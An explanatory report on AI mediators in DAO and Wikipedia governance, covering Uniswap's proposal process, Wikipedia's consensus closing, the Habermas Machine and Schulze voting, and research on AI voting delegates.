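# AI mediators in DAOs and wiki communities: how a model's wording can bias what groups agree on

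## How DAOs and wikis reach decisions, and where an AI mediator fits

An AI mediator is a language model that reads group members' opinions on a question and drafts a text for them to accept, amend or reject. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write statements that people with opposing views could endorse. Human mediators have long done similar work, usually for a few parties in one room, but a language model can read hundreds of comments in seconds, which makes it attractive to online communities that govern themselves in writing.

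The members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) govern shared funds or software by votes recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The members of a wiki write and edit its pages together; Wikipedia is the largest. In both, a decision usually ends in a piece of text, and small differences in wording can matter, such as whether a fund "may" or "will" pay a contractor, or whether an article presents a claim as fact or as somebody's opinion. Whoever drafts the text therefore has some power over the outcome, even without a vote. A model that drafted for many groups would have that power in all of them, and any consistent bias in its wording would recur across their disputes.

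### A DAO proposal, from forum post to code

Uniswap is software for exchanging cryptocurrencies, and the holders of its governance token, UNI, decide how it changes. It uses token-weighted voting, in which a member's voting weight equals the number of tokens they hold or others have delegated to them. Holders who don't want to follow every proposal can pass their votes to a delegate, who votes for them, as Blockworks explained in *Uniswap Holders Vote on Governance Shakeup To Avoid Bad Ideas*.

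In late 2025, Adams, Ng and Walsh asked these holders to approve a large package of changes in *UNIfication Proposal* (2025). Part of each trading fee would go toward destroying ("burning") UNI instead of to the people who supply the exchange with currency. The DAO would also burn 100 million UNI from its treasury. Uniswap Labs, the company that led the software's development, would receive 20 million UNI a year for growth and take over most of the staff of the Uniswap Foundation, which handled grants and governance support.

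Under Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, a proposal starts with at least seven days of discussion on a public forum. Uniswap calls this phase a "request for comment", which is also the name of a quite different Wikipedia procedure. Most early replies to UNIfication were positive. One delegate team asked whether the currency suppliers would leave for rival exchanges once their fee fell from 0.3% to 0.25% of a trade. Another member wanted the fees to build up a treasury, and complained that the post read more like an announcement than an invitation to discuss UNI's future.

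The next step is an informal poll, the "temperature check", which runs for five days on the voting website Snapshot. The result isn't binding, but a proposal needs at least 10 million UNI in favour to advance. UNIfication advanced, and its text then changed. At the time of the poll, the terms between Labs and the DAO existed only as a draft letter of intent. A two-person committee negotiated the actual contract afterwards, and Adams and colleagues posted it on 18 December with a note that it deviated from the letter. Voting opened the next day. The version that Adams, Ng and Walsh put to the binding vote also has eight function calls (the commands that the software runs if a proposal passes), up from five in the forum post. The three additional calls sign agreements on the DAO's behalf.

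A member needs 1 million delegated UNI to submit a binding proposal. Voting starts after a two-day wait and runs for seven days, and the proposal needs at least 40 million UNI in favour. This minimum, called a quorum, stops a handful of holders from deciding while everybody else is away. The UNIfication vote ended on 25 December with 125,342,017 in favour and 742 against, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Both figures count tokens, so they don't show how many people voted. After a compulsory two-day delay, anyone could trigger the eight calls.

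Few voters can read such code, so some members check it for the rest. Later in the *UNIfication Proposal* thread, one reviewer simulated the calls and found that they did what the proposal promised, with some oddities. For example, the prose named "Ben Jones" as a party to one agreement, while the agreement on the blockchain named "DAO Jones LLC". The slip looks harmless, but it shows that DAO members vote on both the prose and the code, and that the two can differ.

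### A Wikipedia dispute, from reverted edit to summary

Wikipedia has no tokens and, for most content, no binding vote. Under its consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until somebody disputes or reverts it (restores the earlier version). The first editor should then try a compromise wording. If that fails, the two sides move to the talk page, the article's discussion page, and argue from policy, sources and common sense. If they still cannot agree, they can bring in outsiders, for example through a request for comment (RfC), a formal discussion that invites the wider community to settle a question.

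A dispute over one sentence in Wikipedia's article on Zionism went through the full process. *News from ANI, AN, RSN, BLPN, ELN, FTN, and NPOVN* (JPxG, 2025), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, covers the last stage, an appeal. Editors had held a request for comment (RfC) on the sentence, which was a recent addition. A closer, the uninvolved editor who ends a discussion and records what the participants agreed, then wrote ten paragraphs that included a finding of consensus that the sentence met Wikipedia's neutrality policy and should stay. In July 2025 an editor appealed, alleging among other things that the sources did not support the sentence and that the closer had merely counted how many editors took each side. Within five days, the community upheld the close and banned the editor who had appealed from the topic.

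Accusing a closer of counting heads is serious because closers are supposed to weigh arguments. Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, an essay by editors that doesn't have the force of policy, explains the method in detail. Arguments count for more the better they rest on Wikipedia's policies and guidelines, and for nothing if they have no such basis. If fourteen editors want a sentence removed because they dislike it, and six want it kept and cite good sources, the closer can find for the six. Numbers matter more where a policy needs interpreting, since they show which reading the community favours. As a very rough guide, discussions that end in "no consensus" tend to have between 30 and 70 per cent support, and the article then usually keeps its earlier wording.

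The closer must describe what others decided and add no decision of their own. Editors call a breach of this rule a supervote. Siding with an emotional majority whose position plainly contradicts policy also counts as a supervote on Wikipedia. The rule is hard to follow in practice because, under the same advice on closing, closers choose what to emphasise in the summary and how much weight to give each argument. Closers with doubts can ask colleagues on Wikipedia's "Discussions for discussion" page, and the advice for the most contentious cases is to use a panel, typically of three administrators.

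Observers disagree about what to call the result. The volunteer newspaper The Signpost (2026) placed the RfC between consensus and voting, but closer to consensus, and the researcher Amy Zhang told MIT News that RfCs have "much less of a voting mentality" than other channels. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who is now one of its critics, argues in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* (2026) that closing picks a winner among competing views and makes no earnest attempt at compromise. This seems largely right about the closing step, since closers are advised to discard arguments that lack a basis in policy. But under the consensus policy, editors should seek compromise earlier, while they are still rewriting the passage and trying to win over dissenters. An AI mediator would fit most naturally at that earlier stage.

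### The two procedures side by side

| | Uniswap | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone with an account can comment on the forum; only votes backed by UNI count | Any editor can comment, unless a ban covers them or the topic |
| What gives a member weight | Tokens held or delegated | Arguments that rest on policy and sources, with numbers as support |
| What the final text does | Code moves funds and changes settings; agreements bind the DAO | The close settles the wording for now and guides later disputes; editors carry it out by hand |
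| How members can reverse it | A new vote, where the effect is reversible at all | An appeal against the close, or a new discussion |

In practice, DAOs and wikis differ most in how easily they can reverse a decision. Under the UNIfication package, a later vote can cancel the part of the growth budget that Labs has not yet earned, but nobody can recover the 100 million burned tokens. On Wikipedia, consensus can always change, although editors may treat an attempt to reopen a recent decision as disruptive. A badly worded draft can therefore do more lasting damage in a DAO than on a wiki.

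Wording affects a member's influence more on Wikipedia than in a token-voting DAO, where a large token holder has the same number of votes however clumsily they write. An editor's objection carries more weight the better it connects to policy, so a model that restates "this sentence is unfair" as a point about the balance of sources strengthens the objection. If the model did this for some editors but not others, it would shift the outcome even without inventing an opinion.

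### What counts as an AI mediator

Under the definition at the start, an AI mediator must work from members' opinions and write text the group could adopt as its own, and the group must keep the power to refuse or change that text. Several other roles for a language model look similar but fail one of these conditions.

A summariser reports what people said, but nobody adopts the report as a common position. *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (WikiConference, 2019) presents Wikum, a tool that helps people summarise a long discussion by tagging, grouping and condensing it piece by piece. Early studies with eight frequent RfC closers suggested that it could help with large RfCs.

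A discussion moderator manages the conversation, for instance by keeping people on topic or removing abuse, and leaves the positions to the participants. The volunteers on Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard are called "moderators", but they suggest compromises to the parties, so they are human mediators in the sense used here.

An AI delegate votes or argues on behalf of one or more members, whereas a mediator is supposed to be neutral. A DAO could use both, in which case the mediator would draft text for other models to vote on.

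An AI judge decides the outcome. A model that closed RfCs would be a judge, since its finding would stand unless somebody appealed. Its job would also differ from a mediator's, because closers are advised not to create a solution where the discussion has none, and creating one is most of a mediator's job.

A bot that summarises a forum thread just before a DAO votes is harder to classify. If it posts its summary under the thread and members vote on the proposal as its human sponsors wrote it, the bot is a summariser, because nobody accepts or rejects its text. Its summary may still sway the vote. A bot could accurately summarise the first UNIfication replies as "members welcomed the proposal and asked some questions about fees" or as "members asked whether the proposal would drive away the people the exchange depends on". A token holder with only five minutes to read could well vote differently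 depending on which summary they saw.

The bot would become an AI mediator if its words entered the proposal. Uniswap, for example, requires the Snapshot poll to include a brief overview of the proposal, with its key components and any changes since the forum stage. A bot that wrote this overview from the forum discussion, for members to correct or vote down, would be drafting part of what they vote on. The same software can therefore be a mediator one week and not the next, depending on what the group does with its text, but biased wording is a risk in both cases.

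### Where a model can change the wording

A model can enter either procedure at five points: the question, the summary, the draft, the revision and the record of the outcome.

A group's decision starts with how the question is framed, which is easy to overlook. Wikipedia asks for neutral wording in an RfC because "should the article mention the allegation?" and "should the article repeat an unproven allegation?" invite different answers. In a DAO, much depends on which measures are put to a single vote. UNIfication combined the new fees, the burn, the growth budget and the transfer of staff, so a holder who wanted the fees but disliked the transfer could not vote on them separately. A model that helped to frame the question could split such a package or keep it together.

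Latecomers learn what the argument is about from a summary, and most people join a long thread late. The summary can omit an objection, or include it without the reason for it. On Wikipedia, the closer is likely to read the summary, so an omission could affect how much weight the closer gives an argument.

The draft shapes the rest of the discussion because members tend to respond to the text they are given. The UNIfication member who wanted a treasury had to argue against a finished plan for burning tokens. If an AI mediator had first written a draft from members' opinions, it might have included the treasury as an option, or left it out as a minority preference.

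A group is most likely to miss a change when a text is being revised. The contract between Labs and the DAO changed after the informal poll, and voting opened one day after the final version appeared. Humans negotiated that contract and announced that it differed from the earlier letter. But a model revising a text after each round of comments could make dozens of smaller changes, and members would need a marked-up comparison to find them. While Uniswap's Seatbelt tool simulates what a proposal's code will do, Uniswap's published process has no equivalent for prose and no step that tests whether a revised text still reflects what members asked for.

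A model can also introduce bias when it records the outcome of a decision. In ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for the Ethereum blockchain, the steps after a vote include announcing the result in a tweet. The wording of that tweet leaves little room for bias, because the vote count is public and the code is fixed. On Wikipedia, later editors treat the closer's summary as the decision. They cite it when the subject comes up again, and few of them reread the discussion. If editors had agreed only that reliable sources make a claim, a model that wrote "editors agreed that the claim is accurate" would have changed what the community decided.

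## How an AI mediator turns many opinions into one text

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine as a "caucus mediator", which hears each party in private and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works at the draft and the revision, two of the five points at which a model can change a group's wording.

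### From private opinions to a final choice

In the experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?". The members didn't talk to each other. A round went like this:

1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. The machine wrote several group statements from these opinions.
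3. The members ranked the statements, and a voting rule turned their rankings into one winner.
4. Each member wrote a private critique of the winner.
5. The machine wrote a new set of statements, using the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner.
6. The members ranked the new set, and the same rule picked a revised winner.
7. The members chose between the first winner and the revised one.

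For every statement the machine shows members, it first generates 16 drafts and picks one by simulating an election among the members. The members themselves then vote on four such statements, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), so they never see 60 of the 64 drafts generated for each ballot.

Two language models run the simulated election. A generative model writes the 16 drafts. A personalised reward model then scores how much each member would agree with each draft, based on that member's opinion and their critique, if there is one. Five members and 16 drafts make 80 scores, which the machine converts into five predicted rankings.

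The reward model learned from people who had ranked statements in earlier sessions. Tessler and colleagues broke each ranking into pairs ("this person put A above B") and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that somebody prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

With equal scores the chance is 50 per cent. If A leads by one point, it is 73 per cent.

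The machine uses only the order of the scores in the election, not their size. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding up scores would assume that one person's strength of feeling can be measured against another's, and could reward members who exaggerate. They also report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. A lot therefore depends on the reward model's predictions. If it wrongly predicts the preferences of a member with an unusual view, the drafts this member would have liked may be eliminated before members vote, and the human ranking can't restore them.

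### The Schulze rule

Both the simulated and the human election use the Schulze method to combine rankings. For every pair of drafts, the method counts how many members rank one above the other. If one draft beats every other in these comparisons, it wins.

Sometimes no draft beats every other draft head to head. Suppose nine members rank drafts A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a circle. The Schulze method breaks the circle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its narrowest victory. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, and therefore wins, because its direct victory over B has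 a strength of 7, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5.

The voting method matters because a language model that answers the same request 16 times will often write nearly the same thing. Suppose five of nine wiki editors want an article to attribute a disputed claim to its source, and four want to remove the claim. The model writes three almost identical drafts that attribute it and one that removes it. If each editor could vote only for a favourite, the attributing drafts might get two, two and one votes, and removal would win with four, even though most editors oppose it. In pairwise comparisons, each attributing draft beats removal by 5 to 4, however many copies there are. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones.

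Chooi and colleagues point out that this protection covers only exact clones, meaning drafts that every voter ranks together with no other option in between. If one editor dislikes an adverb in one of the attributing drafts and so ranks removal above that draft but below the others, the guarantee no longer applies, and near-copies can affect the result unpredictably. Chooi and colleagues also object that the rule will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority.

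*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, among the organisations that adopted the method for internal votes. Wikimedia later switched to a different rule.

### How people responded to the statements

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through an online crowdsourcing site. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one random member of each group the mediator. They trained these mediators and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. In each round, the other members compared one statement from the human with one from the machine, with no critique step. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

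The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. A group of 155 outside raters also found them clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

This advantage is real but modest. The human mediators were trained but not professional, and their text still won more than two in five comparisons. It is unknown how well a skilled mediator or an experienced Wikipedia closer would do. The AI had a much larger advantage in speed, taking seconds where the humans took several minutes.

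The evidence for the critique round is stronger. In three further cohorts totalling 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the first winner between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured it only because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everybody wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a version of the machine that received the critiques and from one that didn't. They still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

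People's positions also moved, and group agreement rose by about eight points on average after the sessions. Group agreement is the gap between the share of members who agree with a position and the share who disagree, so a group split 4–1 scores 60 points and one split 3–2 scores 20. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

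Tessler and colleagues also had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without a group statement, and agreement in those groups did not change. This suggests that mediation, not just exposure to other views, increased agreement in the mediated groups. But people who only read opinions also skipped the critique round, so they had less reason to think through objections. Members couldn't answer each other in either arrangement, so the result can't show that the machine would produce more agreement than an ordinary discussion on a forum or talk page. The effect may not depend on AI either, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

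Most of these people had signed up for paid online studies, so Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Over three weekly sessions, participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier cohorts had, and agreement rose again. The researchers also checked the machine's statements for political slant and found no sign that slant had caused the shifts.

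### Later work with newer models

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. The drafting model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the reward model had 1.4 billion. Tessler and colleagues also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more modern model, which they gave instructions but no special training. The specially trained Chinchilla system did better, and they expected the same training on a larger model to improve the results further. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current chatbots could do.

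Later studies have mostly replaced human participants with simulated ones. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett and colleagues, 2025) kept the Chinchilla mediator but trained language models to stand in for participants. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a mediator presents sets of short statements to simulated lawmakers over five rounds, compared with two in the original study. The lawmakers' positions stay fixed, so the design can test whether the text comes to represent them better, but not whether they change their minds.

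Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that fairness plays no part in the Habermas Machine until the voting starts, after a model has already produced all the drafts. Their method builds the statement piece by piece, estimating how well the possible next words suit each member and searching for the text that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It did better than the Habermas Machine by that standard, although language models again stood in for the members.

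The most direct challenge comes from *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a study of a public website of the same name. On the site, AI delegates interview their users, write opinions for them, propose group statements and rank those statements. The Schulze rule then combines the rankings to pick a winner. The study compared this procedure with nine other ways to produce one statement, using ten of the site's deliberations and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Two judge models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read each delegate's profile and opinion and decided which of two statements suited that delegate better.

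Habermolt's full procedure beat the statement from a single chatbot request in 62 per cent of the decisive comparisons according to the OpenAI judge and 93 per cent according to the Anthropic one. But a design closer to the Habermas Machine, in which one model wrote 15 drafts and the delegates ranked them, lost to the single request, winning 24 and 36 per cent respectively. This design differed from the machine in that its prompt asked for deliberately varied drafts and it used a different rule to count the rankings. The test also covered only ten deliberations, and no human judged the texts. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that writing many drafts and having them ranked helps a current model as much as it helped Chinchilla.

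### A chatbot that summarises the thread

The simplest design is to paste a discussion into a general chatbot and ask for the common position, which any DAO member or wiki editor can already do. This single request replaces the candidate set, the predicted rankings and the election, so there is no longer an explicit rule for how much each person's view counts.

The wording of the request then strongly affects the text the model produces. In the Habermolt comparison, the basic request asked for a position that the majority would actively endorse. Adding an instruction to be specific raised the text's "actionability" from 1.8 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, as scored by the OpenAI judge. The two judges disagreed about whether the specific version still represented the delegates. It won 26 per cent of comparisons with the basic version under one judge and 87 per cent under the other. A community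 that relied on a model to check its summaries could therefore get opposite answers from different models.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 675 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real donations among charities. Each group tried three conditions in random order: a chatbot that summarised the discussion, one that asked questions to head off problems such as premature agreement, and no chatbot. By the definitions used here, these chatbots were moderators or summarisers, not mediators, because nobody adopted their text. Neither chatbot significantly increased agreement, but most groups ended up close to full agreement anyway, which left little room for an increase.

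Participants preferred the discussions with a chatbot, often because they felt more included, although the balance of who spoke barely changed. The chatbots also affected where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received on average 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising chatbot than without one, and 5.5 points less with the questioning one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot restated one member's unusual split, the other members used it as a reference point. A thread summary in a DAO could likewise turn a budget figure that only one person had proposed into a reference point for the group.

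### Dynamic Deliberation

*Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford, describes a method called "Dynamic Deliberation", in which people discuss an issue with each other online over several rounds. Between rounds, a model writes statements that might express a consensus, and participants vote on them. The model then proposes focal points for the next round, meant to refine and extend any agreement that has begun to appear. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, keeps members apart, and a thread summary usually comes after the discussion has ended.

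Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, which were also more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views, which is encouraging for wiki disputes, where entrenched editors are often the problem. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also runs an open-source platform, deliberation.io, with separate tools for questioning participants, ordering comments and drafting policy. It has used the platform with partners in the United States and Ghana.

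Of the three designs, this one looks most like what DAOs and wikis already do, because members can still rebut each other in public. It also gives the model more influence over the agenda, because the model suggests what to discuss next, while in the Habermas Machine the question stays the same throughout. If early votes show agreement on a grant's size but not on who should receive it, a model that looks for emerging consensus may steer the next round toward the size, and the harder question could go undiscussed.

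### What changes in a DAO or on a wiki

In the Habermas Machine's small, closed groups, the same five people wrote the opinions, ranked the drafts and criticised the winner. On a governance forum or a talk page, somebody can join partway through with a new objection and a new proposal. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that online deliberation platforms explicitly aim to let participants add ideas as they go. Habermolt allows this by having no rounds. When a new statement arrives, the site inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. But that position is a placeholder, not anybody's opinion, and users rarely correct what the site does for them. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. A DAO that worked this way would need a deadline for changes to the text, or members might vote on a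 version that few of them had read.

The Schulze method protects a group against duplicate drafts, but it doesn't stop one person from taking part under several pseudonyms. The experiments recruited known individuals, while on a wiki one person with four accounts could submit four opinions and receive four predicted rankings. In a DAO, extra accounts don't add tokens, but they do add comments, and a mediator that reads the forum could treat one persistent holder's view as a popular one.

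The reward model was trained on short, self-contained opinions about British public policy, so it is poorly suited to long threads. Forum users reply to and quote each other, joke, and sometimes withdraw earlier claims. A person or another model would first have to work out what each user now thinks. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once, but they tested groups of no more than five, and a model that can read a thousand opinions won't necessarily represent each of them well. Threads also omit the views of people who read without posting, who in a DAO may include holders with enough tokens to decide the vote.

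In the simulated election, every member's ranking counts once, but neither Uniswap nor Wikipedia decides that way. A DAO could weight the rankings by tokens. Snapshot, the site that hosts Uniswap's informal polls, already lets each DAO choose its own voting method and its own way to calculate voting power, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). But with token weighting, a holder with 51 per cent of the tokens would decide every pairwise comparison, and the "group" statement would be that holder's favourite draft. Counting every account equally would let holders gain votes by spreading their tokens over as many accounts as they like. It could also produce a text that most members support and the largest holders then vote down.

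The weight an argument carries on Wikipedia is even harder to build in, because it depends on policy and sources. The reward model predicts what people will endorse, and the statement with the highest predicted endorsement may rest on arguments that the editor closing the discussion has to discard. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so if most editors in a dispute are misinformed, its draft is likely to contain the same errors.

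Finally, the statements in the experiments were not binding, so people could endorse one because the process seemed fair, without agreeing to act on it. In a DAO, adopting the text may transfer money, and someone must be responsible for every clause. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that a mediator link each clause to the comments behind it, and test the link by removing a comment and regenerating the clause to see whether it changes. The draft would also name the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and people would have to ratify it. This proposal has not been tested yet.

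A binding text also has to be specific, which may reduce support for it. Low and colleagues argue that a statement close to everybody's view tends to use generic language, while one that names an actor or a deadline will lose some people. The two judges gave Habermolt's full procedure, which they rated the most representative of the ten, only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for actionability. On that scale, 2 means a direction without specifics, and 4 means a commitment that names who must do what. A DAO starting from such a statement would still have to add the amounts, dates and recipients, and its members would need to vote on that longer text, not on the one they had endorsed.

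## AI mediators and AI delegates in DAOs

Members can correct a mediator's draft only if they read it, and in many DAOs few members even vote. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that turnout is often well below 10 per cent of eligible members. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) cites turnout as low as 20 to 30 per cent of token holders on critical votes, and reports that in many DAOs fewer than ten participants hold over half of the voting power.

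Capponi and colleagues collected 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs, including Uniswap and the lending service Aave. The median proposal drew 145 voters, and a quarter drew ten or fewer. Few votes were close, and the winning option received 94 per cent of the voting power on average.

Members without the time to vote can let a human delegate vote for them, but this gives a few people more power. AI delegates could also represent absent members. They would raise turnout, but they wouldn't spread power more evenly, since each delegate would have the same voting weight as its owner.

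### Buterin's proposals

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed several reforms to DAOs in early 2026. In January he criticised token voting as inefficient and easy to capture, and named privacy and decision fatigue as problems that new designs should address, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). In February he explained how AI could help.

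Buterin argues that DAO members face thousands of decisions in many fields and lack the time or skill to judge them all. *Personal AI agents could solve DAO failures* summarises his view that delegation leaves a small group in control, while members who delegate lose their influence as soon as they click a button. He would instead give each member a personal agent, a language model that learns the member's values and votes accordingly. According to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the agent would bring important matters to the member and supply the relevant context before asking for an answer. In this report's terms, the agent is an AI delegate for one person.

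Buterin also proposed "public conversation agents", which are closer to AI mediators. He argues that averaging people's views won't produce a well-informed decision if each person has only some of the relevant information, and that a better process would pool what many participants know before asking them to respond. The article on MEXC cites Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and software groups the voters by their answers. Buterin suggested adding language models that summarise what participants have in common. Such an agent would count as a mediator only if its text became the proposal.

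A third group of proposals concerns privacy. Some decisions depend on information that members don't want to publish, such as a contractor's pay. AI agents could process it inside secure hardware, or through multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data. Members could also use zero-knowledge proofs to show they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet or their choice. According to a news report on MEXC, this would make bribery and coercion harder and stop small holders from copying large ones.

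Privacy would also make a mediator harder to check. If the opinions behind a draft are secret, a member who suspects that the draft misrepresents those opinions can't check. The DAO would need other evidence of which model ran and what input it received.

Buterin opposes letting AI make the decisions itself. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian, and warned that it "leads to slop when AI is weak" and maximises the danger once AI is strong. In March he wrote that people should rethink when and how it makes sense to build "democratic things", including DAOs, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Questions the “Democracy” of Web3 Governance*.

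### Should members cast their own votes?

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with Buterin about the problem but rejects his solution. It argues that a personal agent has to interpret its owner's values, which people can express directly by voting themselves. BeTrueCore, a project that hasn't built its software yet, would therefore let AI agents read information but never vote. It would encrypt the votes and hide the results until all votes were in, so that voters couldn't follow the majority.

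The objection to interpretation is sound. A member might generally favour low spending and still want to pay for an urgent security repair, and an agent that knew only the general preference would vote against it. But BeTrueCore's design doesn't solve the attention problem. Each participant would make seven decisions a day, which could take one to two hours. Most people who ignore DAO votes are unlikely to accept that.

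Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* helps compare the two positions by distinguishing deterministic mechanisms, which always produce the same result from the same inputs, from those that depend on judgement, such as courts. A vote count is deterministic because 51 per cent always wins under majority rule. Schneider had long assumed that online governance needs deterministic software at its foundation, but AI agents have made him doubt this, "quite reluctantly".

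When an AI mediator drafts a proposal before a vote, the votes are still counted deterministically. The draft may differ from one run to the next, but members can read it and reject it. A personal agent that votes for its owner makes the ballot itself unpredictable. Given the same instructions, it might vote yes on one run and no on another, and its owner would probably never find out.

### What researchers have built

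Capponi and colleagues tested a voting agent, DAO-AI, on their 3,383 past proposals. For each one, the agent collected the text, the forum discussion, the votes cast so far, similar earlier proposals and market data. Its model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then had to choose the option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth and give its reasons. In 92.5 per cent of cases, it chose the option that had won. The agent didn't represent any particular member, so the test is weak evidence of whether a personal agent can follow its owner's values.

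Jansen and Verdot wanted DAOs to record why they make decisions, and not only the result. In their system, each decision has a question, a set of options and a list of criteria, such as technical feasibility and financial risk. Voters rate how well each option meets each criterion on a scale from 0 to 100. The system multiplies each rating by the criterion's weight and adds up the results:

score of an option = sum of (weight of criterion × rating on criterion)

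Suppose feasibility has a weight of 60 and security a weight of 40. If "yes" scores 80 on feasibility and 30 on security, it gets 6,000 points. If "no" scores 50 and 70, it gets 5,800. The proposal passes, but members can see that security is its weak point. If it had failed, its sponsors would know what to fix.

Jansen and Verdot would automate this procedure in three steps. First, people do all the rating. Next, AI agents that simulate groups such as users and experts take over the rating, while people keep the final decision. In the last step, the agents' scores determine the outcome without human approval, which would make the system an AI judge. The design can also discount ratings that fall far from the average, to protect against manipulation. This could discount the rating of an honest member who noticed a risk everyone else missed.

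So far, Jansen and Verdot have tested only how well the models' decisions match people's. They ran three OpenAI models on 102 past PowerDAO votes from December 2023 to September 2025. GPT-4-mini's decisions matched the DAO's in 66.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5-mini's in 54.9 per cent and GPT-5's in about 52 per cent.

*AgentDAO* (Ao, Liu and Zhang, 2025) instead turns a plain-language request into the code that a DAO executes. One model labels the parts of the request, such as the action, the asset and the amount. Another finds similar examples and writes a short program in a simple language made for DAO proposals. The system converts this program into blockchain commands, simulates them, and tries again if it finds an error.

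Ao and colleagues tested the system on 155 proposals that the lending service Compound had already carried out. It reproduced 139 of them, or about 90 per cent: 102 exactly, and 37 in different code with the same effect. The 16 failures came mainly from ambiguous requests and from actions the simple language couldn't express. In four of them, the code ran and had an effect similar but not identical to the original's. These may be the most dangerous errors, because the proposal appears to work.

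AgentDAO follows one person's instructions, so it isn't a mediator, but a DAO could use it after a mediator has helped members agree. If the mediator won broad support with vague wording, a model that then filled in the missing details by itself would be making the decision.

There are also plans for personal agents in particular DAOs. Capponi and colleagues mention proposals for AI voting agents in Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a network built on Ethereum. The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has described "digital twins" that would learn a member's views and vote for them. These plans are closer to Buterin's idea than DAO-AI is, but they provide no evidence of how often an agent would vote as its owner wishes.

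Jansen and Verdot's system and DAO-AI only replayed past votes, and AgentDAO only recreated past proposals. None of the three tests showed a mediator's text to members of a working DAO. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, reviewed 118 academic papers and 20 industry projects on AI agents and blockchains, and found only isolated work on AI in governance. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, write that research on DAOs often overlooks how members deliberate. That oversight may be one reason there is more evidence on AI voters than on AI mediators.

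### Does agreement with past votes show good judgement?

An agent can match past votes without judging any proposal. PowerDAO accepted 70 of the 102 proposals in Jansen and Verdot's test, so a program that always voted yes would have matched 68.6 per cent of its decisions, more than any of the three models did.

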